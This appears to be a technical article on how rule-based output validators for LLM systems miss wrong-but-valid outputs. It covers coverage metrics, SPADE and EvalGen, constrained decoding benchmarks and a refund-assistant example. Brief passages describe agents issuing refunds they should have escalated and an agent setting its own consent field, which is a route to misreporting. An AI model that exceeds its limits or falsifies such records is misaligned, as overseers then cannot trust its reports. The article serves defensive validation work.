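# Measuring what hand-written output validators miss in deployed LLM systems

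## What output validators do and how their errors are counted

An output validator is code that accepts or rejects the output of a large language model (LLM) by fixed rules, without calling another model. Companies use LLMs to extract fields from invoices, write database queries and route support requests. In many of these jobs, the output goes to another program, which expects a certain format, often JSON (text with named fields). That program acts on the output by storing a record, sending an email or moving money. Engineers put a validator in front of the program to stop bad outputs before they have any effect.

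A validator makes an error when it rejects a correct output (a false alarm) or accepts a wrong one (a miss). Misses usually do more harm than false alarms and are much harder to count.

### Where a validator sits

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between layers of control over a model's output in a benchmark of business tasks. The model's host can restrict generation to text with a declared structure, and the application then runs its own validation on the returned value. An accepted value may still misrepresent the source document, and a live system usually has no answer key to check it against.

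Restricting a model's output to a set format has become reliable. In its Structured Outputs guide, OpenAI promises that responses will fit the developer's schema unless the model refuses or the reply reaches the length limit. It also warns that these outputs "can still contain mistakes".

Many LLMs now work as agents, calling software tools in a loop until a job is done. The position of a check matters more in these systems. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* notes that an output check runs only for the agent that produces the final answer, so it can miss a tool call made earlier by a different agent. The guide recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

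Developers choose separately what happens after a rejection. The software can block the output. It can return the error message to the model and ask again, as Verma (2026) did in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, with up to three retries per step. It can also hold the action until a person decides; OpenAI's example is an agent cancelling a customer's order. *OnFail Actions*, from the documentation of the Guardrails AI validation library, lists some softer options, such as repairing the value in code, dropping the offending field, or letting the output through and logging the failure, which makes the validator a monitor.

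### The main kinds of rule

Most validators combine several of these:

- A schema check tests only form: required fields, data types and allowed values. For instance, a currency field must hold either USD or EUR.
- A regular expression is a pattern that a string of characters must fit. Verma's pattern for identifiers demands a lower-case letter first, then 2 to 30 lower-case letters, digits or underscores.
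- A range rule puts bounds on a number. OpenAI's sample schema for weather reports allows temperatures from −130 to 130.
- A cross-field rule compares parts of one output with each other. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), which concerns tables from clinical trials, the code recomputes each percentage from its count and its denominator and compares the result with the printed figure.
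- A lookup compares the output with stored data. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a rule that compares the payment method proposed for a refund with the one on record for that order.
- A rule on a tool call decides whether an agent's action may run at all. The refund tool in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) refuses any single refund above $500. In one set-up where the tool had no such limit, a refund went out in 54 of 60 trials of a request that the agent should have escalated.

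These categories overlap. A JSON schema can also include patterns and numeric bounds, so engineers often call all of these checks "schema". But cross-field rules, as Verma notes, have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so the provider cannot enforce them during generation and the application needs its own code to check them.

Any of these rules can reject a good output. Verma asked for the identifier of something whose name was a street address, and a model returned 888_7th_avenue. This matches the name but fails the pattern because it starts with a digit. building_888_7th_avenue would have passed, but the task didn't specify that form over other conforming ones.

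A dictionary lookup also cannot establish that an output is correct. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, let researchers attach validators that check a model's answer against a dictionary, for example when the task is to give a word's base form. An answer can be in the dictionary and still be the wrong base form for the sentence, so the team treats acceptance by the validator and correctness as separate outcomes.

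### How a validator differs from a judge model

A second model can also act as a judge. It reads the output, often along with the instructions and some context, and gives a verdict. It can apply criteria that nobody knows how to write as code. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested judges on investment-banking work, where one criterion may require the judge to open a spreadsheet and a slide deck and decide whether the argument for an acquisition fits the analysis.

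Model judges add time and expense to every decision. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole dialogue before each action that changes a record. That system made 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and lengthened the simulations by 74% on average. Their own fixed rules took microseconds per decision and called no model.

Fixed rules also give the same verdict every time they check the same output against the same data. This makes a validator easy to test, but it also means the validator will keep missing the same kinds of error. Some systems combine fixed rules with rules that rely on a model. In the clinical-trial system, the model-based rules can only propose items for review, and fixed code or a person decides whether the table is wrong.

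### A refund assistant

An online shop might use an LLM to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message and recent orders, then outputs an order number, an amount and a reason. A validator checks this output before a payment program uses it to issue the refund.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a broken shade. She has two recent orders: the lamp (R-20418837, $64) and a desk fan (R-20418873, $71), which works. The model gets the amount and the reason right but picks the fan's order number.

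| Check | Rule | Model's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Three fields; amount is a number, the others are text | All present, types correct | Pass |
| Amount limit | More than $0, at most $500 | 64.00 | Pass |
| Order-number format | "R-" and eight digits | R-20418873 | Pass |
| Keywords in the reason | Contains "damaged", "late", "missing" or "wrong item" | "Lamp arrived damaged" | Pass |

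The payment goes out against the wrong order. The shop's records now show a refund for a working fan, and the customer could still claim a second refund for the lamp.

A wrong-but-valid output satisfies the schema but is wrong for the task. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave restaurant orders to several models. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and a model returned a valid object with avocado in both.

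More rules would help the shop, but they might not catch this error. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 rules for a retail agent. They include checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the shop has delivered it, and that the refund goes to a payment method on record. If the customer bought both items with the same card and both have arrived, the fan's order passes these three checks too. To catch the error, a rule would have to match the item in the complaint, which is free text, to the item in the order.

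### Four outcomes and three rates

Every checked output falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Correct acceptance (*A*) | False alarm (*B*) |
| Wrong output | Miss (*C*) | Caught error (*D*) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- coverage = *D* / (*C* + *D*), the share of all wrong outputs that the validator rejects
- false-alarm rate = *B* / (*A* + *B*), the share of all correct outputs that it rejects
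- pass-through error rate = *C* / (*A* + *C*), the share of accepted outputs that are wrong

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage and false alarms this way for a whole set of checks, where an output passes only if every check accepts it.

Sorting outputs into the rows requires a reference label, the verdict that counts as true. These labels cost money and are sometimes wrong. Dücker and colleagues paid two bankers to judge each of 2,464 criteria independently. The two agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of checker errors, cites a sample of database-query problems in which 62% of the items had annotation errors.

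The pass-through error rate is the figure that matters to whoever receives the outputs. As a measure of the validator it is misleading, because it depends heavily on how often the model is wrong in the first place. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the coverage and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

pass-through error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With no validator at all this is simply *p*. Some invented figures for 10,000 outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% throughout, show the effect:

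| Wrong outputs | Coverage | Misses | Accepted outputs | Pass-through error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 80 | 9,881 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 9,811 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 1,600 | 9,520 | 16.8% |

The validator in the top row misses four out of five errors, even though more than 99% of the outputs it passes are correct. The bottom row has the same coverage and false-alarm rate, and differs only in that the model makes more errors.

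Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has a similar defect. In the banking data, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a checker that approved everything would be 66.3% accurate while missing every unmet criterion.

Coverage also needs careful interpretation, because it is an average over different kinds of error. *FinVerBench* (2026) includes a rule-based checker that tests 15 relationships between figures in company accounts, along with accounts that contain known errors. The checker raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between two financial statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-over-year figures. The size of an error made little difference, because detection depended on whether a rule tested the relationship in question. A single coverage figure for that checker would therefore depend mostly on the mix of errors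 in the test set.

### "Positive" has two opposite meanings

Papers on checking rarely use the terms in the table above. They use "true positive" and "false positive" instead, but define a positive in different ways. In some papers, a positive is a valid solution that should pass. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *VerifierBench*, a test of model-written checkers, as do *Checking the Checkers*, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) and *TinyV* (2025). Others, including *FinVerBench* and Dücker and colleagues in their main score, count a fault that should be caught as a positive.

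| Source | A positive is | "False positive" means | "False negative" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | a valid solution | miss | false alarm |
| *Before the Model Learns the Bug* | a correct output | miss | false alarm |
| *TinyV* | a correct answer | miss | false alarm |
| *Checking the Checkers* | a correct answer | miss | false alarm |
| *FinVerBench* | an error | false alarm | miss |
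| Dücker and colleagues | an unmet criterion | false alarm | miss |

The meaning of "recall" changes along with them. Dücker and colleagues use it to mean coverage, while *Checking the Checkers* uses it to mean the share of correct answers that pass. The rule-based checkers of mathematics answers in the latter paper have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. This means that at most 1% of the answers they accept are wrong, and that they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Their coverage can't be calculated from these two figures, because neither includes the wrong answers that the checkers caught.

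Reported error rates also have different denominators. In *TinyV*, models re-graded 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and 38.5% turned out to be correct. This is a share of rejections, and calculating the false-alarm rate would also require the number of correct answers that passed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports a "false positive rate" of 0.869 for a faulty checker of JSON tool calls. The denominator there is all wrong outputs, so the checker's coverage is about 13%.

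From here on, figures from every source appear as misses, false alarms, coverage, false-alarm rate and pass-through error rate, whatever the original terms were.

### Why misses are harder to count

False alarms are easier to find than misses. When a validator rejects an output, there is an error in the log, a retry, a payment on hold, and perhaps an annoyed customer. An engineer looking for false alarms can read the rejected outputs, and the list is usually short. When a validator misses a bad output, the payment program runs normally, the customer with the broken lamp gets her $64, and nobody has a reason to open the record.

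Finding misses by reading accepted outputs is slow when errors are rare. In the top row of the invented figures, 80 of the 9,881 accepted outputs are misses. Someone who reads 100 accepted outputs at random has about a 44% chance of finding no misses.

Retries make errors even harder to count. If the refund validator rejects a reason because it lacks a keyword, the model may add the word "damaged" without correcting the wrong order number. Counting every attempt gives one caught error and one miss, while counting only final outputs gives one miss. Verma counts every attempt separately, which suits a study of how outputs fail but would overstate a validator's coverage.

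Shankar and colleagues point out that neither coverage nor the false-alarm rate can be computed exactly, because nobody has the full set of outputs that a system might produce. For a fixed batch, however, the false-alarm rate is easier to approximate than coverage. Suppose the engineer reads all 119 rejections in that top row, finds 99 false alarms and 20 real errors, and assumes that every accepted output was correct. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 99 out of 9,980, or 0.99%, against a true value of 1%. Estimated coverage is 100%, against a true value of 20%.

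## Turning requirements into checks

Coverage is a share of the wrong outputs, so calculating it requires deciding what counts as wrong. That decision usually starts as a list of requirements, such as sending the refund to the right order and refunding no more than the customer paid. Developers turn part of the list into rules. The people who label outputs as correct or wrong often work from the same list.

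The list of requirements limits every later measurement. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong. Sixty of them break a requirement on the list, and the validator rejects 48 of those. The other 40 break a requirement that nobody wrote down, and the validator accepts them all. Labellers who follow the list mark these 40 as correct, so they report coverage of 48 out of 60, or 80%. True coverage is 48%. Labelling more outputs would not close the gap, because the labellers would repeat the mistake.

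### Mining requirements from prompt edits

Developers often notice a fault while testing a prompt and add an instruction to fix it. SPADE, which Shankar and colleagues built in 2023 and early 2024, makes use of this habit. It analyzes a prompt's edit history and treats each edit as a clue to a requirement.

SPADE's running example is a prompt for a note recommending a film. The third version adds that the note should be concise, the fourth sets a limit of 100 words, and the seventh forbids any mention of the user's race or ethnicity. SPADE compares each version with the one before it and marks which sentences were added or deleted. It uses all the edits, not just the final prompt, partly because developers delete instructions to save money but still expect the same behaviour.

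The researchers categorized the prompt edits made to 19 pipelines, each with 3 to 11 versions of its prompt. (A pipeline here is a prompt template and the model call that uses it.) About 35% of the edits were structural: they tidied the prompt or set a format such as JSON. The other 65% changed the content of the task, such as what to include or leave out, how many items to give, or what tone to take. A schema check mainly covers the structural edits.

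SPADE then generates candidate checks by having GPT-4 list criteria for each edit in plain English and write Python functions to test them. A vague criterion can produce several functions. For "concise", one function might allow at most three sentences, another might allow at most 25 words, and a third might ask a model whether the response is concise. The third is a model judge rather than a validator, and SPADE's results mix the two.

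Some of the generated code tested the wrong thing. When a prompt included an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated". An off-topic response that didn't contain those phrases would pass.

### Choosing a small set

The researchers tested SPADE on nine pipelines, with about 75 labelled examples each. GPT-4 produced between 15 and 106 candidate checks per pipeline. Keeping all of them was useless because every output failed at least one, which gives 100% coverage but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

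Removing bad candidate checks one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. An output fails if any check rejects it, so false alarms add up across checks. In a pipeline that suggests outfits, 67 candidate checks each had a false-alarm rate of 25% or less, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs.

SPADE therefore chooses the checks as a set:

minimise the number of checks kept, subject to coverage ≥ *α* and false-alarm rate ≤ *τ*

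The test used *α* = 60% and *τ* = 25%. Standard optimisation software solves the optimisation problem in about a second, but it can only measure coverage on the labelled sample. In a pipeline that writes emails to new customers, it kept only one of 24 checks, because that check alone caught all 55 bad examples. A check for a failure that doesn't occur in the sample catches nothing there, so the software drops it. For example, it would drop a 200-word limit if all the labelled outputs were short.

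SPADE's answer to missing failure types is subsumption. One check subsumes another if it already catches everything that the other would catch. For instance, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two items subsumes a check that it is a JSON list at all. The second version of SPADE changes what the software minimises:

number of checks kept + number of dropped checks that no kept check subsumes

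Dropping a redundant check lowers this total by one, but dropping a check that might catch something new doesn't, so SPADE tends to keep that check even if the sample contains no error of its kind. GPT-4 identified the pairs in which one check subsumes another, and on average 82% of those pairs were correct. A wrong pair can lead SPADE to drop a useful check.

| How the checks were chosen | Checks kept in all nine pipelines | Average false-alarm rate | Average coverage of the labelled sample |
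|---|---|---|---|
| Every check with a false-alarm rate of 25% or less | 235 | 32% | 99.7% |
| Smallest set within both limits | 18 | 12% | 75% |
| Same limits, with subsumption | 168 | 10% | 93% |

Shankar and colleagues report that subsumption gave 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures than the simple filter. Both figures are differences in percentage points. The share of candidates kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 32% to 10%. Average coverage also fell, by about 7 points.

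These coverage figures are probably too high for new outputs, since the researchers chose the checks and scored them on the same examples. They also created or collected the examples for eight of the pipelines. Only the outfit pipeline had examples from a company, and SPADE with subsumption caught 62% of its bad outputs. Subsumption also can't help with a requirement that never appeared in a prompt, because SPADE has no candidate check for it.

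### What developers ask for

A larger collection of prompts, *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of which checks developers want. It pairs 2,087 prompt templates with 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. The templates come from a public hub run by LangChain, a company that makes tools for LLM applications.

The breakdown by type adds up to 10,476 criteria. Output format is the most common type, with 2,393. Output format, length limits (679) and choices from a fixed list (315) together make up about a third of the total, and code can check nearly all of them. Code can rarely check the 1,850 criteria that require the model to follow its instructions without adding anything unrequested, the 883 about style or the 836 about truthfulness.

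GPT-4o wrote the criteria for each of the developers' prompts. It drafted a list, added what it had missed, and then removed any criterion that was wrong, redundant, irrelevant or "difficult to validate". When the researchers reviewed a sample of the finished lists, they found almost nothing to add. However, the last step removes the requirements that a validator is likely to miss. For a prompt that asks for the main points of a financial table, the researchers count "no more than five highlights" as a good criterion and "specific and not overly broad" as a bad one, because it is vague and hard to measure. A reader of the summary might care more about the second. The dataset therefore probably understates the share of developers' requirements that fixed rules can't check.

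Prompts also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. The shop with the refund assistant might never tell the model that the item it refunds should be the one the customer is complaining about.

### Requirements change during grading

People often discover unwritten requirements when they look at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this among users of a tool called EvalGen. A model suggests criteria from the prompt, and the user edits them. The user then grades outputs as good or bad while a model writes several candidate checks for each criterion. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that agrees best with the user's grades.

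Nine people who build LLM applications tried it on a task with 100 tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known entities in each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The researchers call these changes in criteria "criteria drift."

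Criteria drift affects reference labels as well as rules. If "all" becomes "most" halfway through grading, two identical outputs can get opposite labels, and measured coverage changes even though the validator hasn't. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Regrading the early outputs under the final criteria would remove this inconsistency, but the researchers doubt that criteria ever settle completely. A new model or prompt produces different outputs, and people may then revise their criteria again.

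Even a stable criterion can mean different things to different people. All nine participants wanted no entities with hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for a hash sign in the output and suited only the second participant.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. They chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, which gave it fewer checks than SPADE on both tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, both with a false-alarm rate of 39%. For summaries of medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, and both caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

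The way participants reviewed the results made it easy to overlook bad outputs that the checks had passed. Given a table of verdicts on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine participants looked through the rejections for mistakes. Only one went through the table output by output to see whether the checks had caught the bad ones.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, later tested criteria drift with ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five models. Everyone wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after seeing three outputs, and the criteria drifted again. One dietitian added a rule against diets she considered harmful after an output recommended them. Lay users mostly asked for clearer or more practical answers.

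The models, by contrast, added criteria for things that the outputs already contained, and none for errors or gaps. Before seeing any output, a dietitian had required the answer to state a cereal's sugar content, while a model added a similar criterion only after an output had mentioned it. These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better. Experts and lay users also wrote criteria around features that they had just seen and liked.

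Drift can therefore mean that the reviewer has discovered a real requirement or has lowered the standard to fit what the model produces. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be either. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any output and, where the budget allows, review outputs afterwards. A team that keeps its original criteria can at least see which requirements it has relaxed.

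### Code, a model judge or "not checked"

For each requirement on the list, the developer can write code to check it, have a model judge it, or record that nothing checks it. Participants in the EvalGen study preferred code for formats, counts and required phrases, and a model for anything fuzzy. One chose a model whenever they couldn't think of a suitable Python function.

Many requirements need splitting before they can become checks. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If code handles the whole requirement, it will approve any on-time disclosure that mentions a conflict.

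Rhodes tested whether models can sort requirements this way. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled 832 conditions, each taken from a longer rule or test, as either something a fixed procedure could settle from stated facts or something that needed judgement. Variations in the instructions and wording brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The models also erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge, while Llama 3.1 labelled 37% of the conditions that required judgement as checkable.

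On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four models leaned towards calling conditions checkable by code. They misclassified between 29% and 71% of the judgement calls this way, and GPT-4o, which had been the most cautious on regulations, did so most often. This mistake leads to misses, because code then approves outputs that nobody has assessed.

Rhodes attributes the mistake to rules that look like they can be checked mechanically. For example, one rule forbids the agent from setting *customer_consent_logged* to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a check that reads it only confirms that the agent claims to have consent.

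Requiring all four models to agree helped on the regulations, where 97% of the conditions they unanimously called checkable were checkable, but it found only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, the models agreed on 41 conditions and were wrong about seven of them. More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on the regulations, but the new agreements were right only 58% of the time.

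The evidence is limited, partly because another model supplied the reference labels for the regulations and only 24 of the credit agent's conditions were judgement calls. As a check, a person labelled 53 FINRA rules. The models again disagreed, but this time all of them leaned towards caution. Two of the four models date from 2024, and Rhodes did not test a frontier reasoning model. A small reasoning model, added later, made the dangerous mistake on 92% of the credit agent's judgement calls.

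People can also decide too early that code can't check a requirement. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software that runs coding agents, describes four requirements that the software's developers had wrongly filed as impossible to check mechanically. To enforce a rule about a programmer's intent, the check only had to detect evasion of the rule, which is an edit and leaves a trace. The developers had assumed it would have to determine the intent itself. They now accept "not checkable" only after someone has tried to write the check.

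Trying to write the check is a better test than asking for an opinion, because it shows which data the check would have to read. Rhodes took a similar approach, in which a model writes a check that must read fields the agent cannot alter, respond when those fields change, and return the same verdict when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's rules, this approach admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. That 15% error rate is only slightly better than the 17% from unanimity. A check can also pass these tests but cover only part of its rule, as happened when a check enforced only one of a rule's three clauses.

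Human review of the finished code is not dependable either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers reviewed model-written statements of what a function's result must satisfy. They recognised correct statements 74% of the time and were much worse at spotting incorrect ones. Their ratings of a statement's completeness correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs it could detect. Many reviewers compared each clause with the documentation, which may not reveal what is missing.

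### Requirements for the refund assistant

For each requirement, the shop can list the evidence available when the check runs, how the rule uses it, and what the rule leaves out. The table assumes that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and that customers click a button to choose a refund or a replacement.

| Requirement | Evidence at check time | Rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
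| The order belongs to the customer | Login and order record | Code: the customer numbers match | Which of the customer's orders is the right one |
| The refund is for the item in the complaint | Customer's message and the items in recent orders | Code: if the message names exactly one recent item, the order must contain it | Messages that name no item or several, such as "the shade is broken" |
| The amount is no more than the customer paid | Price paid and earlier refunds | Code: amount ≤ price paid minus earlier refunds | Refunds that are too small |
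| The request is in time | Carrier's delivery date and date of the message | Code: no more than 30 days apart | Wrong delivery dates; exceptions that staff would allow |
| The customer wants a refund, not a replacement | Website's record of the button clicked | Code: the record shows "refund" | A change of mind later in the conversation |
| The stated reason matches the complaint | Customer's message and the model's reason | Model judge: does the message support this reason? | The judge's own errors |
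| The shop refunds each item only once | Refund records | Code: no earlier full refund for this item | Earlier refunds recorded against the wrong order |
| The item is really damaged | Customer's word, sometimes a photo | Not checked | All false claims |

The evidence column shows where a rule would rely on the assistant's own claims. A field in which the assistant reports that the customer agreed to a refund would repeat the problem with the credit agent's consent field. The website's record is better evidence because the assistant can't write to it.

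The "not checked" entry means that the validator will accept every false claim of damage that meets the other rules. If the shop counts those refunds as wrong outputs, the validator's coverage falls. If the shop excludes them, it needs to note that next to the coverage figure.

In the earlier mix-up between the $64 lamp and the $71 fan, the ownership and amount rules accept the output. The second rule catches the error, but only because the customer wrote "lamp". If she had written "the shade is broken", the refund would have gone through.

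A stricter rule that the amount must equal the price paid could catch that version too, since $64 does not match the fan's $71. But the rule would reject a correct partial refund, such as $15 for a new shade, and it would miss the error if the lamp and the fan cost the same.

The mistake also defeats the rule against double refunds. If the customer asks again and the model picks the right order this time, the request passes that rule because no earlier refund is recorded for the lamp.

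## Measuring wrong outputs that pass a schema

Most of the refund rules compare the model's output with other data, such as an order record or the customer's message. A schema check uses only the output, so it cannot determine whether the lamp's order number or the fan's is correct. Counting the errors it misses requires known correct answers, so nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, not live traffic.

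### What a schema can express

Besides types, allowed values, patterns and numeric bounds, the JSON Schema standard can limit the length of a list and forbid duplicates in it. It can also make a rule depend on another field, so a shop could require a delivery address if the outcome is "replacement".

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) illustrates the limits of validation with an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024. A model returns the date as 2024-02-31 and the total as 1530.50. The date fits the usual digit pattern, but a calendar check would reject it. No general schema could reject the total, because $1,530.50 is a normal amount for an invoice.

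### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. A constrained decoder adds a filter before the pick:

1. It works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens could come next.
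2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.
4. It repeats these steps until the object is complete.

JSON Schema (2025) published an explanation of the method by .txt, a company that sells a decoder. In its example, the model has just written the label of a name field. The schema requires a name to be text, so the decoder removes every token that would start a number or a list.

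Some rules are much harder to enforce during generation than others. A decoder needs very little memory to enforce a fixed list of values. It has to track which brackets are still open to handle nested objects, and store every earlier item in a list to prevent duplicates. According to .txt, no tool enforced if-then rules or bans on duplicates during generation as of December 2025.

### Parts of the standard that tools skip

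*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from public software projects, and tested six decoders on them. It counted the schemas each decoder accepted and the schemas for which the finished output satisfied the whole schema. The table gives both figures for schemas that describe function calls and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Decoder | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: output valid | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: output valid |
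|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more of them than any other decoder, but most of its outputs violated the schema. The comparison is rough because the open-source tools ran a small Llama model and OpenAI's service ran its own.

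Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source decoders on the standard's official test suite, which covers 45 features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid object for 38 features, and Guidance for only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema for 25 features, compared with three for XGrammar.

A developer notices immediately when a decoder refuses a schema, but if the decoder accepts the schema and ignores one of its rules, the developer may believe the rule is being enforced. Running a full schema check on the finished output removes that risk and adds almost no overhead.

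These results describe software from early 2025. Guidance did best, and the project behind it hosts the benchmark. Newer tools still have gaps. *DConstrain* (2026) presents a decoder for diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The decoder failed on 18.6% of its test schemas. About three quarters of those failures came from schema features it could not handle, and nearly all the rest came from limits on time or memory. Verma adds that commercial providers differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, and that the strictness can change from version to version.

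### Three scores for each output

A useful test records whether each output parses as JSON, whether it satisfies the schema, and whether it is correct. The wrong-but-valid share is the fraction of all outputs that satisfy the schema but are wrong. The pass-through error rate is the fraction of schema-valid outputs that are wrong, so the two are equal if every output is valid. If some outputs are invalid, the wrong-but-valid share can rise just because more outputs become valid, even if the model makes no more mistakes.

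A schema check rejects nothing if the decoder has already enforced every rule in the schema. Its coverage is then zero, and it misses every wrong output.

A team can measure the effect of enforcing a schema by running the same inputs twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the decoder enforcing it.

### OrderBench: valid but wrong restaurant orders

Li's restaurant orders are part of OrderBench, a benchmark that uses this paired design. It has 300 orders from a seven-item menu, 30 in each of ten categories. Some orders are simple, while others conflict with an allergy or ask for something the restaurant doesn't sell. The model has to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it for safety, and list the items and the customer's dietary constraints. Code then compares the result with a hand-written answer.

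Four open models processed every order in both modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Schema enforced | Valid | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | No | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
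| Qwen3 30B | Yes | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted even though the order conflicted with an allergy or diet, or included something that wasn't on the menu. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries."

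| | Correct answer | Qwen3 30B, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Rejected for safety | Accepted |
| Items | None | Fries with cheese sauce |

For the two larger models, enforcement made no statistically significant difference to correctness. Llama's share of correct orders rose slightly under enforcement, and it accepted fewer unsafe ones. But assuming every correct order also satisfied the schema, its wrong-but-valid share rose from 37% to 64% under enforcement, because about a third of its outputs had been invalid without it. A team that watched only that share would conclude that the model had become much worse.

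"Correct" is also a strict standard here. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS got only 37% of the dietary conflicts right, failing 19 of 30. Yet it chose the wrong status in only four of all 300 orders. So in at least 15 of the 19 failures, it chose the right status but got some other detail wrong, such as the list of constraints, which a restaurant might not mind as much.

A validator with access to the menu could catch many of the serious errors. With the schema enforced, 16.2% of all outputs contained something that the menu didn't offer, such as pineapple on a burger. Li's claim that a schema cannot prevent this kind of error seems too strong, since a schema can list the permitted toppings. But a model that can't write "pineapple" might choose another topping instead of asking the customer. Another 8.1% of outputs applied a change to the wrong number of items, and a rule would have to interpret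 the customer's message to catch those.

OrderBench covers one small menu, one prompt and one provider, and each order is a single message. Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant.

### Small models under an enforced schema

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested whether enforcing a schema itself makes models less accurate. The main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic and logic, in five output formats, producing 15,000 outputs across the three models. The main comparison is between a prompt that asks for JSON and an enforced schema that allows only the answer.

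| Share of all outputs | JSON requested in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Nearly all of the increase in the last row comes from outputs that used to be invalid, so enforcement mainly turned errors that a parser would have caught into errors that it would miss. The share of outputs that software could use correctly fell by only one point. The pass-through error rate was already 80% without enforcement and rose to 89% with it.

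Ray defines the constraint tax as

tax = max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement)

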